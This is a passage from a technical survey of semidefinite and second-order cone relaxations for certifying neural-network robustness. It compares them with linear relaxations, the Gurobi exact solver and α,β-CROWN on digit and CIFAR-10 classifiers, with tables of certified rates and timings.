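(m + b)(x + 1) ≥ 2v and (m − b)(1 − x) ≥ −2v.

Plain order 1 can violate the linear inequalities. If the previous layer is fixed so that v takes its largest value, m + b, and x is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the average of xv is zero. Order 1 allows this, although the linear inequality forces x = 1. For every network with at least two hidden layers, there is a linear objective for which the linear relaxation gives a tighter bound than order 1.

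The remedy is to replace xv ≥ 0 with four quadratic constraints:

(x + 1)v ≥ 0, (x − 1)v ≥ 0, (x + 1)(m − s) ≥ 0, (1 − x)(m + s) ≥ 0.

The first two hold because x has the same sign as v. The last two are products of quantities that are never negative, so they tell us nothing new about the network itself. They do tell order 1 something new, because

(m + b)(x + 1) − 2v = (x − 1)v + (x + 1)(m − s).

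A similar identity gives the other linear inequality, so the tightened order-1 relaxation is at least as tight as the linear one for every linear objective. This does not hold in general without the last two constraints.

Order 2 already implies these product constraints. Since x² = 1, multiplying xv ≥ 0 by the square ½(1 − x)² gives (x − 1)v ≥ 0. If the k-th nonzero weight is w and its input from the previous layer is p = ±1, then ¼(x + 1)²(1 − wp)² equals (x + 1)(1 − wp). Summing over k gives (x + 1)(m − s). For the first hidden layer, whose inputs are continuous, the box limits replace the squares (1 − wp)². Every proof from the linear relaxation becomes an order-2 certificate, so order 2 is at least as tight as it. The tightened relaxation has the same guarantee with much smaller matrices.

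A further saving works only at order 1, where each constraint is multiplied by a number rather than a polynomial, so its terms can go to different cliques. For a network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 500 neurons, each clique consists of the first hidden layer plus one input or one neuron of the second layer.

On a random network with 500 inputs and two dense layers of 100 neurons, the linear relaxation gave a lower bound of −77.9 and plain order 1 gave −78.6. The tightened version gave −27.2 and took 795 seconds, compared with 722 for plain order 1.

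### Binary networks against exact solvers

The main test used two digit classifiers, each with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 500 neurons. About 34% of the weights are zero in one network and 19% in the other. The comparison includes the exact mixed-integer solver Gurobi, with a limit of 600 seconds per image. The table shows how many of 100 images each method certified and its average time. The ℓ∞ sizes are in grey levels out of 255. The ℓ2 sizes are 255 times the radius, with pixels scaled to [−1, 1].

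| Network and perturbation | Linear relaxation | Tightened order 1 | Exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% zeros, ℓ∞ 0.25 | 83 | 91 (3.6 s) | 95 (0.04 s) |
| 34% zeros, ℓ∞ 0.5 | 31 | 60 (6.7 s) | 94 (1.2 s) |
| 34% zeros, ℓ∞ 1 | 1 | 21 (11 s) | 50 (252 s) |
| 34% zeros, ℓ∞ 1.5 | 0 | 6 (38 s) | 12 (428 s) |
| 19% zeros, ℓ∞ 0.25 | 14 | 59 (12 s) | 95 (2.2 s) |
| 19% zeros, ℓ∞ 0.75 | 0 | 9 (139 s) | 19 (456 s) |
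| 34% zeros, ℓ2 10 | – | 70 (5.2 s) | 93 (33 s) |
| 34% zeros, ℓ2 20 | – | 36 (20 s) | 30 (447 s) |
| 34% zeros, ℓ2 30 | – | 13 (34 s) | 6 (556 s) |
| 19% zeros, ℓ2 15 | – | 27 (63 s) | 23 (476 s) |

For ℓ∞ perturbations, the exact solver certified more images in every row, despite its time limit. The tightened relaxation was faster only when the perturbation was large, but it certified a few images on which the exact solver ran out of time. For ℓ2 perturbations, a quadratic constraint makes the exact problem harder, and the relaxation certified more images at the larger radii. Over all the tests, the average speedup was 4.5 for ℓ∞ and 11.4 for ℓ2.

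Rounding errors are also easier to handle with the semidefinite relaxation. A tiny numerical error can flip the sign of a neuron, so the exact solver needed a safety margin of 10⁻⁷ around zero. For the semidefinite bound, interval arithmetic can enclose the error afterwards. *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* suggests that exact solvers use such bounds to discard branches, instead of bounds from the linear relaxation.

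### Selected products with small cones

Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, go below the full order-1 matrix. They start from the triangle relaxation and add variables for the squares and for a few selected products ab. Each product has to satisfy two kinds of constraints:

- Four linear inequalities, known as the McCormick envelope, come from multiplying the interval limits of a and b, for example (a − ℓₐ)(b − ℓ_b) ≥ 0.
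- The 2 × 2 matrix containing a², ab and b² must be positive semidefinite, which means (ab)² ≤ a²·b² with each monomial replaced by its own variable.

The second condition is a second-order cone constraint, and solvers can handle thousands of these. Despite the name, it uses only order-1 moments, since no monomial has a degree above 2. In the ReLU equation x² = xv, the selected products appear explicitly, and a remainder with interval limits replaces the others. Selecting more products tightens the bound, but it can't become tighter than the bound from the full order-1 matrix with the same linear constraints.

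In the toy network y = ReLU(u₁ + u₂) + ReLU(u₁ − u₂), the first neuron satisfies x₁² = u₁x₁ + u₂x₁. The envelope gives u₁x₁ ≤ x₁ and u₂x₁ ≤ 2 + 2u₂ − x₁, so x₁² ≤ 2 + 2u₂. Similarly, x₂² ≤ 2 − 2u₂. Together these bounds give y ≤ 2√2 ≈ 2.83, which is the exact value of the relaxation when all products are selected. It lies between the triangle relaxation's 3 and the Shor relaxation's 2.41.

In the main experiments, Maleki and colleagues selected at most 32 products per hidden layer: 16 pairing a neuron in the layer with one in the previous layer, eight pairing neurons within the layer, and eight pairing neurons within the previous layer. They favoured unstable neurons with a wide input range and a strong influence on the score difference being bounded, and selected again for each image and wrong class.

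On a digit classifier with 500 hidden neurons, trained with a semidefinite penalty, the results at ε = 0.1 were:

| Method | Certified | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Linear relaxation | 12.3% | – |
| Selected products with cones | 52.3% | 0.31 |
| Full order-1 SDP | 86.2% | 329 |
| Cascade of all three | 86.2% | 71 |
| Upper limit from attacks | 90.0% | – |

The cascade treats each wrong class separately and moves on to a method that needs more computation only if the previous one fails. The cascade took 45 minutes per image with a faster version of the semidefinite stage.

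The jump from 12% to 52% is hard to explain by the cones. At least 484 of the 500 neurons appear in none of the 16 selected products with the previous layer. For these neurons, the remainder alone must make up x², and its upper limit is at least the square of the neuron's largest possible output. The equation therefore excludes nothing, and the neuron keeps its plain triangle.

Much of the gain probably comes from how the two programs compute their bounds. The linear method ran in PyTorch and uses Eric Wong and Zico Kolter's fast dual formula, which may not reach the optimum of the linear program. Maleki and colleagues note that their proof of the ordering assumes the same interval limits for all methods. The same doubt applies to the results for two small convolutional networks, where the certified share rose from 0% to 86.7% on digits at ε = 0.01 and from 2% to 41% on CIFAR-10, a set of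 small colour photographs, at ε = 0.001.

### Against branch and bound

When its propagated linear bounds are too loose, α,β-CROWN splits an unstable neuron into its on and off cases and bounds each case again, processing many cases in parallel on a GPU. With enough time and memory, it decides every property exactly. Maleki and colleagues gave it 120 seconds per property on a GPU with 12 GB of memory.

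The networks in this comparison are convolutional, with about 4,800 hidden neurons for digits and 20,000 for CIFAR-10. The table shows the networks trained with CROWN-IBP, one of four training methods meant to produce certifiable networks. The samples contain 300 digits and 200 CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Images and radius | Selected products | α,β-CROWN | Upper limit from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
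| Digits, 0.1 | 94.3% | 93.7% | 94.7% |
| Digits, 0.15 (network trained for 0.1) | 8.0% | out of memory | 32.0% |
| Digits, 0.3 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 1/255 | 50.0% | 49.0% | 51.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 39.5% | 39.5% | 39.5% |

Across all four training methods, the cone relaxation led by at most 2.7 percentage points (eight images) and trailed once, by one image. A fixed relaxation can beat an exact search only if the search stops early, so these differences reflect the limits on time and memory. The average times per image were 43 seconds against 40 on digits, and about 305 against 120 on CIFAR-10.

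α,β-CROWN has to store every case that it has not yet resolved, and the number of cases can double with each unstable neuron. This is why it failed at radius 0.15. The cone relaxation has a fixed size and finished, but it certified only 8% of the images.

The full order-2 relaxation is too large to solve for these networks. In the digit network, a single neuron of the last hidden layer and its 1,568 inputs form a clique whose order-2 moment matrix would take about 12 TB to store. Even the order-1 matrix of the 500-neuron network, which a full order-2 relaxation contains, took the solver more than five hours per image.

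Most of these networks also leave little room for improvement. On the 500-neuron classifier, order 1 certified 86.2% of the images and attacks succeeded on 10%, so a perfect relaxation could certify at most about four percentage points more. On the networks trained for certification, at radii up to the one used in training, the cone relaxation was at most 6.7 points below the upper limit set by attacks.

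On the digit networks at radius 0.15, by contrast, attacks failed on 32% and 34% of the images, but the relaxation certified only 8% and 7%. Tighter relaxations could help most in cases like this, where many neurons are unstable and branching runs out of memory. In a network of this size, though, order-2 terms could cover only small groups of neurons, and nobody appears to have shown how to choose groups that close a gap this large.
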